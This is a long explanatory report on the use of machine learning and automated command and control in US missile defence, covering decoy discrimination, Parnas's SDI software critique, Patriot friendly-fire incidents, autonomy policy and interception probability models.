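More detail comes from the agency's awards to small companies. These usually begin with a short feasibility study and, if it goes well, continue with a larger contract for a prototype. Inknowvation, a website that compiles such awards, describes one to Technology Service Corporation, which proposed using machine learning to reduce the effect of clutter, the many harmless objects and signals that powerful long-range radars also detect. In the feasibility study, the company showed that the approach could work "on a surrogate problem",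 a stand-in for the real one. The second contract, worth about 1.5 million dollars, was to adapt the programs to particular radars and check them on measured data and better simulations.

Another contract, for nearly 1.5 million dollars, was for matching each new measurement to the right object. Inknowvation dates it from June 2021 to June 2023. The project relied partly on the idea that even a manoeuvring missile follows a path its owner planned for a purpose, so a program could learn which paths are likely. This should help with manoeuvring missiles, but much less in midcourse, where a warhead and its decoys all coast along nearly the same arc. The project also covered learning which measurements of an object's appearance belong to which track. This could help to avoid mixing up the objects in a threat cloud.

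The awards for classifiers themselves were smaller or less specific. Black River Systems, of New York State, received $149,819 for six months' work on a deep-learning classifier that is distributed rather than run in one place, according to Inknowvation's *Federated Learning for Accurate Object Classification* (2022). Another company, Novateur, proposed a neural network that would combine features from several sensors and use the context of the whole scene to pick out targets among countermeasures and clutter, Inknowvation also reports.

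The Technology Service Corporation, track-matching and Black River contracts total about 3.1 million dollars, less than a twentieth of the price of one ground-based interceptor. They are only part of what the agency has spent, and some of the rest may be classified. They show which uses the agency thought worth exploring, but they are poor evidence of what works, because companies write contract summaries to describe what they intend to do.

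Some of the agency's other AI projects concern command and control. It paid for a 2024 study of software to help choose weapons, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Battle Management for Rapid, Interactive Weapon Selection*. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* describes military leaders' hopes that AI can help them make decisions faster.

### Thirty-seven algorithms for the early-warning radars

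At least one of the radars that defend the US mainland already uses machine learning. Collins called the software, Advanced Object Classification, "a huge success" after the June 2025 flight test. On 3 October 2025, the agency asked companies for information about building a second version, according to GovernmentContracts.us' *Advanced Object Classification (AOC) 1.1* (2025).

DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* summarises the request. The software contains 37 algorithms, uses machine learning, and works without any change to the radars or the signals they send. It is meant to classify objects more accurately when a missile carries countermeasures. The agency did not say how many of the algorithms learn from examples, or what the examples are. In the full text, available on the government tender site BidNet Direct, the agency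 asked companies whether the data they had worked with were simulated or measured and what difficulties they had met.

The agency also wants the new version to keep its classification data in a file that the government can change without going back to the developer. This would help with the slowness that JASON criticized in 2010, but only if someone knows what to put in the file. The plan suggests that stored information about targets will remain important even in software that uses machine learning.

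There is little public evidence of how well the software performs. In April and May 2025 the Space Force's training command tested the upgrade for the Alaska radar by modelling and simulation. DOT&E approved the test plan but did not observe the test, and the public part of its report gives no result. Collins told the House that the software had added to "our ability to classify threat systems". He did not say what the error rate was, how many objects the radar had to sort, or whether any were decoys.

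His judgement is some evidence that the software improved on what the radar had before. But the National Research Council concluded in 2012 that these radars could contribute almost nothing to picking out a warhead, so even a large improvement may not be enough. Suppose the old software could rule out three of 30 harmless objects and the new software can rule out 12. That is four times as many, but the 18 remaining harmless objects and the warhead would still be too many for the present fleet to fire four interceptors at each.

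Five months after Collins testified, another part of the Pentagon described the current tools less favourably. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, asked companies for AI software that would turn scattered sensor data into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) quotes the unit's statement that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects" and to keep their models of threats current. These are two of the main difficulties in sorting a threat cloud. The unit did not say which tools it meant, so its statement doesn't directly contradict Collins.

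The new software should merge radar data, satellite images, video and secret intelligence reports, and attach a confidence score to each alert. The unit wants results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. A warhead covers about 35 km in five seconds. People on the ground with 20 minutes to plan can tolerate that delay, but it is far too long for a kill vehicle in its last moments. Bidders should also show large gains in speed and accuracy over existing systems. Peck does not report how accurate those systems are, so outsiders won't be able to work out the winner's accuracy from its improvement.

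### What a program can do with simulated shapes

An early open study, *Using a Kernel Adatron for Object Classification with RCS Data*, shows that accuracy can be high when the data are tidy. Byl, Demers and Rietman (2010) trained a program to recognize objects in space from their radar reflections, with funding from the US Army's Space and Missile Command. All the data were simulated, and the four classes were geometric shapes (cylinders, blunt-nosed cones, spheres and flat plates with irregular outlines), with no class for warheads or decoys.

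The program did best when it combined signals from two simulated radars that worked at different frequencies. It then identified 99.4% of the cylinders, 95.3% of the cones, all the spheres and 95.6% of the plates. It needed about a thousandth as much computation as a rival statistical method.

Machine learning has improved enormously since 2010, and a modern program might well do better on the same data. The larger doubt is about the data, because the test objects came from the same formulas as the training objects. The developers therefore never tested the program on anything they had not modelled, or on objects that an opponent had designed to pass for another shape. Byl and colleagues acknowledge that they would ideally have trained it on data like those from a real engagement, but for simplicity they began with conditions closer to those of a radar test range.

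### Where the examples would come from

Byl and colleagues also estimated how many examples a neural network needs. If each radar record contains 1,000 measurements, they wrote, developers should have about 10,000 labelled records. Newer methods can often use fewer by starting with a program already trained on other data. Even so, missile defence tests provide few examples. Ground-based Midcourse Defense has had 20 intercept tests since 1999. Each flight can produce thousands of measurements, but they all describe the same few objects, so they teach a program little about other decoys.

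These flights also used American targets, and the later ones left out the hardest objects. Analysts who watch a foreign missile test may not know for certain which object was the warhead, and the attacker may never have flown its best decoys. Developers have therefore turned to substitute data. In a research topic from late 2021, listed by the contract-tracking site HigherGov, the Missile Defense Agency sought AI that could identify objects in crowded scenes. It suggested that companies demonstrate their prototypes on data from the websites of commercial airports and seaports. Data on aircraft and ships is a reasonable way to test whether software can follow many objects at once, but it can't train the software to recognise a warhead.

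Supporters of machine learning can make a good argument for training on simulated data. TRW's software became unreliable when an object differed from a single set of expectations. A simulator can produce a hundred thousand variations of each object's size, motion and viewing angle, and a program trained on all of them should handle surprises that would have misled the older kind. Developers can also simulate failures, such as the balloon that did not inflate properly in July 2000.

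The variations include only what the modellers think of, though, and are only as accurate as their physics. DOT&E keeps reporting gaps in the agency's models of enemy missiles. If a defence trains and tests its classifier on the same models, the test will not reveal errors in them, and the classifier will look accurate despite those errors. Only measurements from real flights can reveal them, which is why the agency's question to companies about simulated and measured data matters.

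Combat is another source of real data. Collins reports that the agency delivered 15 rapid software updates to Navy ships already at sea, using lessons from the Red Sea and the defence of Israel. Those lessons came from shorter-range missiles. DOT&E also cautions that the updates made to the Army's THAAD system after real engagements should undergo proper operational testing.

### What the sensors do not record

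Better software can't use a difference that the sensors fail to measure. Statisticians can put a number on this limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sensor gives one of three readings for each object:

| Reading | Share of warheads | Share of decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 50% |
| Middle | 30% | 30% |
| High | 50% | 20% |

Let *D* be half the sum of the differences between the two columns, ignoring their signs. Here it is half of 30 + 0 + 30, or 30%. If warheads and decoys always gave the same mix of readings, *D* would be zero, and if they never gave the same reading it would be 100%. For any classifier,

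share of warheads missed + share of decoys accepted ≥ 100% − *D*

In this example, a rule that accepts middle and high readings misses 20% of the warheads and accepts 50% of the decoys. A rule that accepts only high readings misses 50% of the warheads and accepts 20% of the decoys. The two error rates add up to 70% in both cases, and no program can get a lower total from these readings, whether engineers wrote it or it learned from a million examples.

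A second sensor of the same quality, whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, raises *D* to 39% and lowers the minimum to 61%. Further independent looks would lower the minimum again, but an attacker could raise it by making the decoys and warheads more alike.

The case for machine learning is strongest if today's programs are far above this minimum, which they may be. A learning program could search the neglected infrared records from forty years of flight tests much faster than people can. The sensors also produce long, complicated signals rather than three simple readings, and engineers who choose a few features by hand may discard useful information. If today's programs already use most of the information, however, the money would be better spent on new sensors such as the planned Discriminating Space Sensor.

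Postol in effect claimed that *D* was close to zero for the objects the sensor observed on the 1997 flight. More powerful software can't settle whether he was right for a given set of warheads and decoys without measurements of them. A program that separated the objects well on new flight data would prove him wrong for those objects. If a program failed to separate them, the cause might be a flaw in the program or the lack of any measurable difference between the objects.

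### An opponent who chooses the inputs

Most uses of machine learning rely on new cases resembling the examples the program was trained on. A program that reads handwriting works because people do not change how they write to defeat it. An attacker who packs decoys has a strong reason to make warheads and decoys look different from those examples.

Machine learning copes with opponents in other fields, such as the spammers and fraudsters who constantly change their methods to get past the filters of email providers and banks. But these companies see a great many new examples every day, can retrain their programs quickly, and can survive some mistakes, whereas a missile defence can't count on a second chance after an error.

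Supporters reasonably reply that an attacker who knows the physics and the location of every radar still doesn't know which combination of small differences a learned program relies on, and can't practise against it. Engineers can also retrain the program during the years that the attacker's decoys sit unchanged inside missiles. A classifier that outsiders can't predict would add to the uncertainty that JASON wanted attackers to face.

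Even the developers of a large neural network may not be able to explain which differences between warheads and decoys it uses. The network will be robust if it relies on a physical difference that the attacker can't easily remove, but if it relies on an artifact of the simulator, it will fail even against an attacker who knows nothing about it. Independent teams of the kind JASON proposed could find out which is the case by flying objects the developers have never seen.

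### Where learning is most likely to help

Machine learning has better prospects in tasks with plenty of real examples and no opponent trying to interfere, such as sorting out clutter. Satellites, old rocket stages and other debris pass over the radars every day, and engineers can identify many of them from catalogues. In June 2025 the Missile Defense Agency tested how the new Alaska radar could help monitor objects in space while still looking for missiles. A program that learned to set aside known, harmless objects would leave more time for the rest, even if it could not recognize decoys. It would help less with debris from the attacking missile, which the radar would not have observed before.

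Speed is a more certain gain. Byl and colleagues' program shows how much computation a learned classifier can save. Training takes a long time, but developers do it beforehand, and the finished program may need only a few calculations for each object. Gopalaswamy and Dant expect Golden Dome's software to have only seconds to decide which apparent launches are decoys or debris. Speed doesn't correct a wrong classification, but it lets the defence look at more objects and look at them more often, and repeated looks are valuable.

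Machine learning should also help combine data from different sensors. A trained program can weigh a blurred radar track against a faint infrared signal without a hand-written rule for every combination, and it can allow for a sensor that drops out. It needs examples in which several sensors watched the same object, which are scarcer than records from one sensor. Any mistake in matching the measurements will also affect its results, so the contract on track-matching may matter as much as those on classifiers.

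A program could also flag an object that is unlike any of its training examples. This is a more modest task than identifying the object, and it would address the worst weakness of learned classifiers, which can confidently mislabel something completely new. The check can still fail, because a different kind of object may resemble the examples in everything the sensors measure.

Even after a correct warning, the commander does not know whether the unfamiliar object is a new decoy, a broken piece of the missile or a disguised warhead, and the cautious response is to shoot at it. A dozen such objects could use up all the interceptors in Alaska and California. An attacker could exploit this by releasing many strange-looking objects. The warning is therefore most useful early in the flight, while the defence still has time to examine the unfamiliar objects with its highest-resolution radar before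 deciding how many to shoot at.

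## Can software that cannot be fully tested be trusted to choose targets?

After a classifier marks an object as suspicious, command and control, the people and software that turn sensor data into orders, must decide whether to fire at it. In a large attack, the software would do most of the work because it would have to track hundreds of objects and match interceptors to them faster than people can. Nobody can test the software in a real attack beforehand, and engineers working for SDI were already arguing in 1985 about whether anyone should trust it.

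### Why David Parnas resigned

SDI had appointed a panel of computer specialists to work out what software the defence would need. David Parnas, who had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft, resigned from the panel on 28 June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his letter. Parnas (1985) wrote in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that his conclusions were not political. He had long done defence research and had not previously objected to it.

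Parnas argued that the programmers would not know their targets. To write a program that recognizes a missile or a warhead, they have to assume how it behaves, how often the sensor must look at it and which signals are noise. The enemy could change some of these things on the day of battle, and would also choose the decoys. Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors" as a result.

The programmers could not test the missile defence system under realistic conditions. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software goes through ground tests and then test flights that closely simulate combat, and faults still turn up in battle. According to Parnas, nobody had ever put a large program into service without such tests.

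A nuclear missile attack would also be over before programmers could find and repair a fault in the software. Parnas thought that military software becomes reliable only because programmers fix it in use. They travelled to Navy ships by helicopter to do this, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers.

These points rested on a more general argument that tests reassure engineers less about software than about a bridge. A bridge that holds 60 tonnes will also hold 50, but a program that copes with 40 objects and with 60 may still fail at 50, because it has an enormous number of distinct states and any of them may contain an error.

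Parnas did not expect artificial intelligence to help. In 1985 it often meant turning human experts' rules of thumb into a program. He thought such programs were hard to predict, and he asked whether any experts could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. Given the job and "all the resources that I wanted, I could not do it", he wrote, and he did not expect 20 more years of research to change that.

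### Eastport's answer

The panel continued without David Parnas and published its answer in December 1985 as the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985*. It agreed with him that there could be no full-scale test short of war, and that software was running into fairly rigid limits on complexity and reliability. But it judged that engineers could develop the necessary computers and programs within several years, provided that they designed the whole defence around the software.

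The contractors who briefed the panel had instead designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the control software as an accessory, at less than 5% of the total cost.

The panel wanted a loosely coupled design, in which the parts of the defence depend on each other as little as possible. Nearby satellites would form a temporary battle group, share their sensor data and choose targets together. A central authority would still give permission to fight and keep an overall picture of the battle, but no master computer would have to follow every object and direct every shot.

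In a loosely coordinated defence, some interceptors would chase the same missile. The panel found that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20%. If a tightly coordinated defence stopped 600 of 1,000 warheads, a loose one would stop about 500. But the loose defence would have simpler software, and losing one part would not disable the rest.

A loosely coupled defence would also be easier to test. The panel pointed out that the United States trusts its nuclear missiles without having fired them all, because one missile's malfunction doesn't generally cause another's. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80% of those missiles to do so in war. Engineers could judge the whole defence from its parts in the same way. They could also simulate very large numbers of battles and feed invented attacks into the real system in orbit.

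Having interceptors operate independently is a good answer to the fear that one faulty computer would bring down the others, but it helps less with decoys. If 100 interceptors each have an 80% chance of success and fail independently, about 80 will succeed, and fewer than 60 successes would be extremely unlikely. But if all 100 carry the same classifier and a new kind of decoy fools it, they will all fail together. Tests of single interceptors against familiar targets would never reveal this.

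The panel's second reason for trusting the nuclear forces was that they are varied, so a countermeasure against one weapon would leave the others effective. A missile defence could get similar variety from several classifiers, built by separate teams and using different sensors. That would help, but less than it appears to if all the teams relied on the same mistaken intelligence about the enemy's warheads.

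The two sides also judged the system by different standards. Parnas took Reagan at his word and asked whether the country could be extremely confident that the system would make nuclear missiles useless. The Eastport panel wanted early versions to leave Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed, and did not expect them to be nearly perfect. Software that nobody fully trusts might meet that standard.

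### The chance of a catastrophic failure

Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment to examine the software as part of its study of SDI. The agency's advisers included Parnas and one of the Eastport report's writers, Charles Seitz. In its 1988 report, the agency called dependable software "a formidable challenge" because it was difficult to test realistically.

The agency's best-known judgement was about the system's first use in war. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation : Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported that the defence would "likely" suffer a catastrophic failure. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, which disputed the finding, gives it as a "significant probability" of such a failure. The second claim is weaker, since a one-in-five chance is significant but not likely. It is still damaging, because the system would probably fight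 only once.

Heritage replied, as Eastport had argued, that decentralized control would make the software simpler. Nobody could settle the matter because SDI ended before anyone had written the software.

### Which arguments have lasted

Parnas's warnings about the size of the software have weakened most. He thought SDI would be the most massive software project ever attempted, but companies now routinely run very large computer networks, and SpaceX keeps more than 10,000 Starlink satellites working together. Engineers can test each software change automatically within minutes. The correctness proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, but in 2009 Australian researchers completed a computer-checked proof for an operating system core of about 8,700 lines.

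His case against artificial intelligence needs revising too. A program that learns from examples doesn't need an expert who can state the rules. But his complaint that "one never knows when the program will fail" still applies to large neural networks, whose workings their developers often can't explain.

Much of today's software is reliable because, as Parnas said, people use it and fix it. A company can release a new version to a few customers, watch what goes wrong and correct it the same day. Some parts of a missile defence are also tested by regular use. Its satellites detect rocket launches every week, and its radars track thousands of objects in orbit. The Missile Defense Agency's software updates to Navy ships in the Red Sea were a faster version of the fixes made by the programmer in the helicopter. But the software that has to find a warhead among unfamiliar decoys, or direct a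 fleet of interceptors against a real salvo, is not tested this way.

The argument about unknown targets has held up best. Programs can now write code from a description of what it should do, and a proof can show that the code matches the description, but neither can show that the description matches the enemy's decoys. Parnas wrote in 1985 that without specifications anyone could trust, automatic programming "is no help at all". TRW's discrimination software illustrates the problem, since the scientists who reviewed it found it well designed but fragile if its reference data turned out to be wrong.

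Simulation could narrow the gap, as the Eastport panel hoped, and computers are far faster now than they were then. But a simulated battle is only as realistic as its models of the enemy, and the Missile Defense Agency has stopped funding its simulation of the whole defence.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot shows what can happen when well-tried software is used in conditions its designers did not have in mind. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and allied forces deployed about 60 Patriot batteries against Iraq's short-range ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005) investigated their performance and judged them a substantial success as a missile defence. The batteries fired at all nine missiles that threatened the areas they protected, destroying eight and probably the ninth.

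Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, one American and one British, killing three crew members, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy one.

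Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions. If every Patriot battery had seen every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friend for an enemy, and the two wrong shots would amount to an error rate below one in a million. Yet two of the 11 targets that Patriot fired at in the board's account were friendly, because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one, by the board's estimate.

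The board could not establish exact causes, but it identified several weaknesses. The electronic system that aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly had performed very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises. Links between air defence units were so limited that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were few missiles and many aircraft. The board recommended that operators have more oversight and control.

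The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, later published *Patriot Wars* (2017), a study of what Patriot could teach the designers of autonomous weapons. According to its preface, the military has decades of experience with highly automated weapons, and not all of it has been positive.

Keeping a person in charge doesn't prevent the opposite mistake of failing to fire at a real threat. Gopalaswamy and Dant recall that on the night of 28 January 2024, a drone struck Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning to it. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the strike killed three soldiers.

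### Golden Dome's command software

The Pentagon has made command and control a priority for Golden Dome, unlike the contractors on SDI's early designs. General Guetlein, the programme's director, calls it the "secret sauce". In January 2026 he said his main aims for the next two years were to set up a basic command and control system and connect interceptors to it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027* (2026) reports that he has described the system as a "glue layer" on top of the individual weapons' existing control systems, and that he wanted it delivered that summer.

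A glue layer, which lets each radar and battery keep its own software, is closer to what the Eastport panel recommended than to a single central computer. The new code also has to work with many older programs that separate teams keep changing. Parnas had listed such independent changes among the things that make large software unreliable.

A consortium of nine companies is guiding development of the command network. A separate group, which lost three members in November, is writing the software for the armed satellites. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* (2026) reports that American forces overseas could later adopt the network. Their use might improve its reliability more than any test at home, because they face real missiles and would find faults while there was still time to correct them.

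The programme had held two large tests by August 2026, one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, told DefenseScoop that the tests checked the software and new connections between sensors and weapons, and strained the test sites more than any earlier trials. The programme wants "to learn where failure is", he said. He promised bigger and more complex tests over the next year if Congress provides the money.

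Tests like these are the right way to find faults in communications and in how programs exchange data. They show much less about how well the software chooses targets. White Sands is only about 160 km long, too short to approximate the half-hour flight of a threat cloud through space. Gibson also did not say whether the software had been tested against any target its programmers did not expect.

### Who decides when the machine takes over

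People who work on these systems distinguish between a human "in the loop", who must approve each shot, and a human "on the loop", who watches the system fire and can stop it. On 14 September 2026 Guetlein said that Golden Dome could have both. He said it can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and shift step by step towards automation when an attack speeds up.

*Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025) reports that Lisa Porter, a former deputy head of research at the Pentagon, argues that the system must be able to make decisions without human input. Wald, of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, told a 2025 audience that "smart fire control" could recommend which interceptors to use and put the human on the loop. He thought this could cut the crew needed for a decision from a dozen to "two men in a can", Defense One reported.

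The kill vehicle's software already makes the last choice of target, in the final minute, when it is too late for anyone on the ground to check. A wrong choice there can let a warhead through. Letting software decide whether to fire adds a different danger, because the target may not be part of an attack.

The pressure to hand that decision to software comes mainly from the boost phase. If a missile burns for 190 seconds, the defence needs 45 seconds to detect it and work out its path, and an interceptor travels at 4 km a second, the interceptor can reach about 580 km. If an officer takes one more minute to approve the shot, the reach falls to 340 km and the area covered shrinks to about a third, so the defence would need almost three times as many satellites. A minute's delay matters far less in the midcourse phase.

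Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, think Guetlein has described a sliding control without saying who would operate it. They ask who would decide that the threat has accelerated, and which shots the system would then take or refuse on its own. They also ask what would happen if an adversary learned which events move the control and could then cause them on purpose.

Three days after Guetlein described the peacetime setting, in which every shot would need approval, he named a surprise strike on the country's leaders as one of the programme's first concerns. Such a strike would begin in peacetime, so the orbital layer would either have a much shorter reach at the start of the war or have to be partly automatic already. The ground-based layers would have more time and could keep to Guetlein's plan.

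Gopalaswamy and Dant propose writing the rules in advance instead. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, which can warn the public within seconds of a radar detection, with no person in the chain, because officials wrote the rules beforehand and have practised them in thousands of real launches. The comparison is helpful, but it understates the harm a mistake could do, because a false alarm sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, whereas a mistaken interception destroys another country's rocket.

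Critics complain that the government has so far contracted for interceptors, satellites and launches, but not for a rule connecting sensors to weapons or a test to prove that such a rule works. A nine-company consortium may be working on this, but the Pentagon has not published its design, so outsiders can't tell.

*Decisions without deciders*, an article in The Space Review, warns that software can act on rules set months earlier before any accountable person can work out why. It calls for ways to audit such decisions. A full record would not stop a mistaken shot, but it would help a government explain the mistake to the country whose rocket it had destroyed.

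### A satellite launch or an attack

Rockets carrying satellites are the most likely to cause such a mistake. Lair and colleagues warn that a defence that fired within 15 seconds might also attack sounding rockets, small research rockets that fall back without reaching orbit.

In its first half-minute, a space rocket looks much like a missile. Both climb almost straight up on a bright flame, and their paths diverge only later. The launch site doesn't always show which one it is. Russia's Dnepr space rocket used the first two stages of the SS-18 missile and lifted off from the same silos.

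Other clues can help a defence tell a space launch from an attack. Governments usually announce space launches to keep ships and aircraft clear, and many rockets leave from well-known civilian sites. The number of rockets is a stronger clue, because a dozen missiles rising together from a silo field have hardly any peaceful explanation except an exercise. Automatic firing is therefore least risky against a large salvo and most risky against a single rocket, but an accidental missile launch or an attack by a small missile state might also involve only one rocket.

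False alarms are a bigger problem here than with Patriot, because no country has ever fired a long-range missile at the United States, so every launch the satellites have detected was something else. Assuming a round figure of 100 foreign space launches a year, if the software mistook one in 1,000 for an attack, a system always on automatic would fire at a peaceful rocket about once every ten years.

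At 100 launches a year, keeping such mistakes below one in a century would require an error rate under one in 10,000. By a common statistical rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 launches without an error, which would take three centuries. Simulations could supply enough launches, but only if they imitate real ones well. The sensible precaution is to keep automatic firing switched off except in a crisis, but a surprise attack could then come while it is off.

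### The Pentagon's rules on autonomy

The Pentagon sets out its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it rewrote in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. A weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

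Most autonomous weapons need a review by senior officials before development and another before they enter service. The directive exempts weapons under human supervision that select and engage objects, though not people, to defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against an attack too quick or too large for people to handle shot by shot. The Army designed Patriot's automatic mode for this kind of situation.

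On a plain reading, the exception would not cover interceptors in orbit, because it is for local defence and a satellite over Siberia would be protecting a whole continent. If the orbital interceptors could choose their own targets, they would need the senior review, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive it for urgent military need. If an officer chose the missile and the interceptor only steered itself to it, the weapon would count as semi-autonomous under the directive and would not need that review. Which rules apply could therefore depend on how Guetlein's sliding control is set.

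The directive also requires realistic tests to show that such weapons work as expected against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. Parnas thought no strategic defence could meet this requirement. Officials can meet it on paper with simulations, but the Pentagon's own testing office has found gaps in the models those simulations would use.

The military's interest in such weapons is growing. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an "Autonomous Warfare Command", which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A new command would not by itself change the directive.

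### Classifiers and general AI models

Officials who say that AI will help run Golden Dome may mean quite different programs. A classifier that sorts the objects in a threat cloud is narrow: it scores them within a fraction of a second and can do nothing else. Engineers can run it on a million recorded or simulated objects and count how many warheads it misses and how many other objects it mistakes for warheads, although these counts may mislead if the examples are poor.

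A general AI model, such as the ones behind chatbots, would not be a sensible choice to steer a kill vehicle. It learns from enormous quantities of text and other material and can respond to almost any request, but its training would not have taught it how a particular warhead appears on a particular radar. It is also far slower than a classifier, and a small change in the wording of a request can change its answer.

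General models could be useful before an attack and for supporting tasks during one. They can write and check code, look for errors in old programs, invent scenarios for exercises and summarize intelligence reports. Peck reports that the software the Defense Innovation Unit asked for in September 2026 should handle intelligence reports as well as sensor data, which puts it somewhere between general and specialized models.

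The difficult case is a general model that advises the officer who has to approve a shot. A person would still formally make the decision, but an officer with 30 seconds to read a fluent recommendation, and no time to examine the radar data behind it, would be in much the same position as the Patriot crews whose training had taught them to trust the software. To learn how often the officer would overrule the model, the Pentagon would have to test the two together, under time pressure, with some recommendations deliberately wrong.

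## How good does the sorting have to be?

The supply of interceptors limits the defence whether an officer follows the software's advice or overrules it. American planning since the 1990s has assumed four interceptors for each suspicious object. At that rate, one warhead and nine convincing decoys would use 40 of the 44 interceptors in Alaska and California.

### Five warheads and 50 decoys

A hypothetical example shows how the classifier's errors affect the outcome of an attack. The defence faces five warheads and 50 decoys, and fires four interceptors at every object its classifier labels a warhead. Each interceptor independently has a 55% chance of hitting, the same rate as in the flight tests.

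A fairly strict classifier might put 95% of warheads and 10% of decoys on the target list. The list then holds 4.75 warheads and five decoys on average, and firing four interceptors at each takes 39. The chance that all five warheads are on the list is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Four shots at the same warhead all miss about 4% of the time (0.45⁴), so the defence destroys any one listed warhead 96% of the time and, if all five are listed, destroys them all 81% of the time. The chance of stopping the whole attack is therefore about 63% (77% × 81%).

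A more cautious commander could loosen the classifier until it kept 99% of warheads, but it might then mistake 40% of the decoys for warheads. The defence would have about 25 objects to shoot at, which would take about 100 interceptors. With that many, it would stop the whole attack 77% of the time. A defence with 44 interceptors could fire two at most of the objects and only one at the rest, and its chance of stopping the whole attack would fall to 21%.

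| Classifier | Warheads kept | Decoys kept | Interceptors needed | Chance of stopping all five with enough interceptors | Chance with 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 20 | 81% | 81% |
| Strict | 95% | 10% | 39 | 63% | 61% |
| Loose | 99% | 40% | 100 | 77% | 21% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 220 | 81% | 2% |

The strict classifier does slightly worse with 44 interceptors because 39 is only an average. Even when all five warheads are on the list, the list also includes more than six decoys nearly a quarter of the time, and the defence then has too few interceptors to fire four at each object.

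Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, published the method behind these sums in the journal *Science & Global Security*. Dean Wilkening, then at Stanford University, wanted people who disagreed about missile defence to be able to compare their assumptions. For *W* warheads and *D* decoys, let *s* be the share of warheads that the classifier keeps, *f* the share of decoys it keeps, *h* the chance that one shot hits and *n* the number of shots at each object. Then:

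interceptors needed = *n* × (*sW* + *fD*)

chance that no warhead gets through = (*s* × (1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ))ᵂ

The chance of stopping every warhead can't exceed *s*ᵂ, however many interceptors the defence fires, because it doesn't fire at warheads it has labelled as decoys. Wilkening calculates that to have an 80% chance of stopping all ten warheads in an attack, the defence must track and correctly label each one with a probability of at least 97.8%, since 0.978¹⁰ is about 0.80.

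Better interceptors help. Wilkening reports that designers in the 1990s hoped for hit rates of 80 to 85%. Two shots at 80% are about as likely to destroy a target as four at 55%, so covering the strict classifier's list would take about 20 interceptors instead of 39. Four shots at 80% would raise the chance of stopping all five warheads from 63% to 77%, the most this classifier allows.

Shoot-look-shoot would save interceptors too. If the defence fired two at each object, checked the result and fired two more only at objects that survived, it would use an average of about 2.4 per object. The strict list would then take 23 interceptors and the loose one 60, which is still more than 44. These figures assume that the defence can reliably see which objects it has destroyed and that it hits decoys as often as warheads. Wilkening also found that covering the continental United States with shoot-look-shoot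 would typically take four to nine interceptor sites, so the country would need about as many interceptors in total as before.

His own example is a defence with 100 interceptors at one site, facing ten warheads. It has an 80% chance of stopping them all if each shot hits at least 70% of the time, the defence tracks and labels at least 98.5% of the warheads, and the list holds no more than 25 objects. (The paper's conclusion allows 2.5 decoys per warhead, but four shots at each of the resulting 35 objects would take 140 interceptors. Its calculations fit 2.5 objects per warhead, with the warhead counted as one of them.)

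### Shots that fail together

The 63% depends on each shot being independent, but a decoy that fools one kill vehicle may fool all four, because they carry the same classifier.

Suppose that in the invented attack something spoils all four shots at a warhead one time in five, and that each shot otherwise hits 69% of the time. The average hit rate is still 55%, but the chance of destroying a listed warhead falls from 96% to 79%, and the chance of stopping the whole attack with the strict classifier falls from 63% to 24%. Firing 100 interceptors at each warhead would barely help, because all of them would still miss one time in five, so the chance of destroying it could not exceed 80%.

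If a fault instead spoiled every shot in the attack at once, the defence would stop all five warheads 59% of the time, close to the original figure, but in one attack out of five it would stop none. A commander who looked only at the chance of stopping all five would hardly notice the change.

Several interceptors may already have missed for the same reason in combat. On 4 November 2017, Houthi forces in Yemen fired a missile at the airport in Riyadh, and a Patriot battery fired five interceptors at it. The American Physical Society reports, from evidence that others collected during and after the attack, that the warhead flew over the interceptors and exploded at the airport. If each interceptor independently had a 55% chance of hitting, all five would miss only about once in 54 attempts. One engagement proves little, and Patriot works inside the atmosphere against much slower missiles,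 but a shared cause fits this case better than bad luck does.

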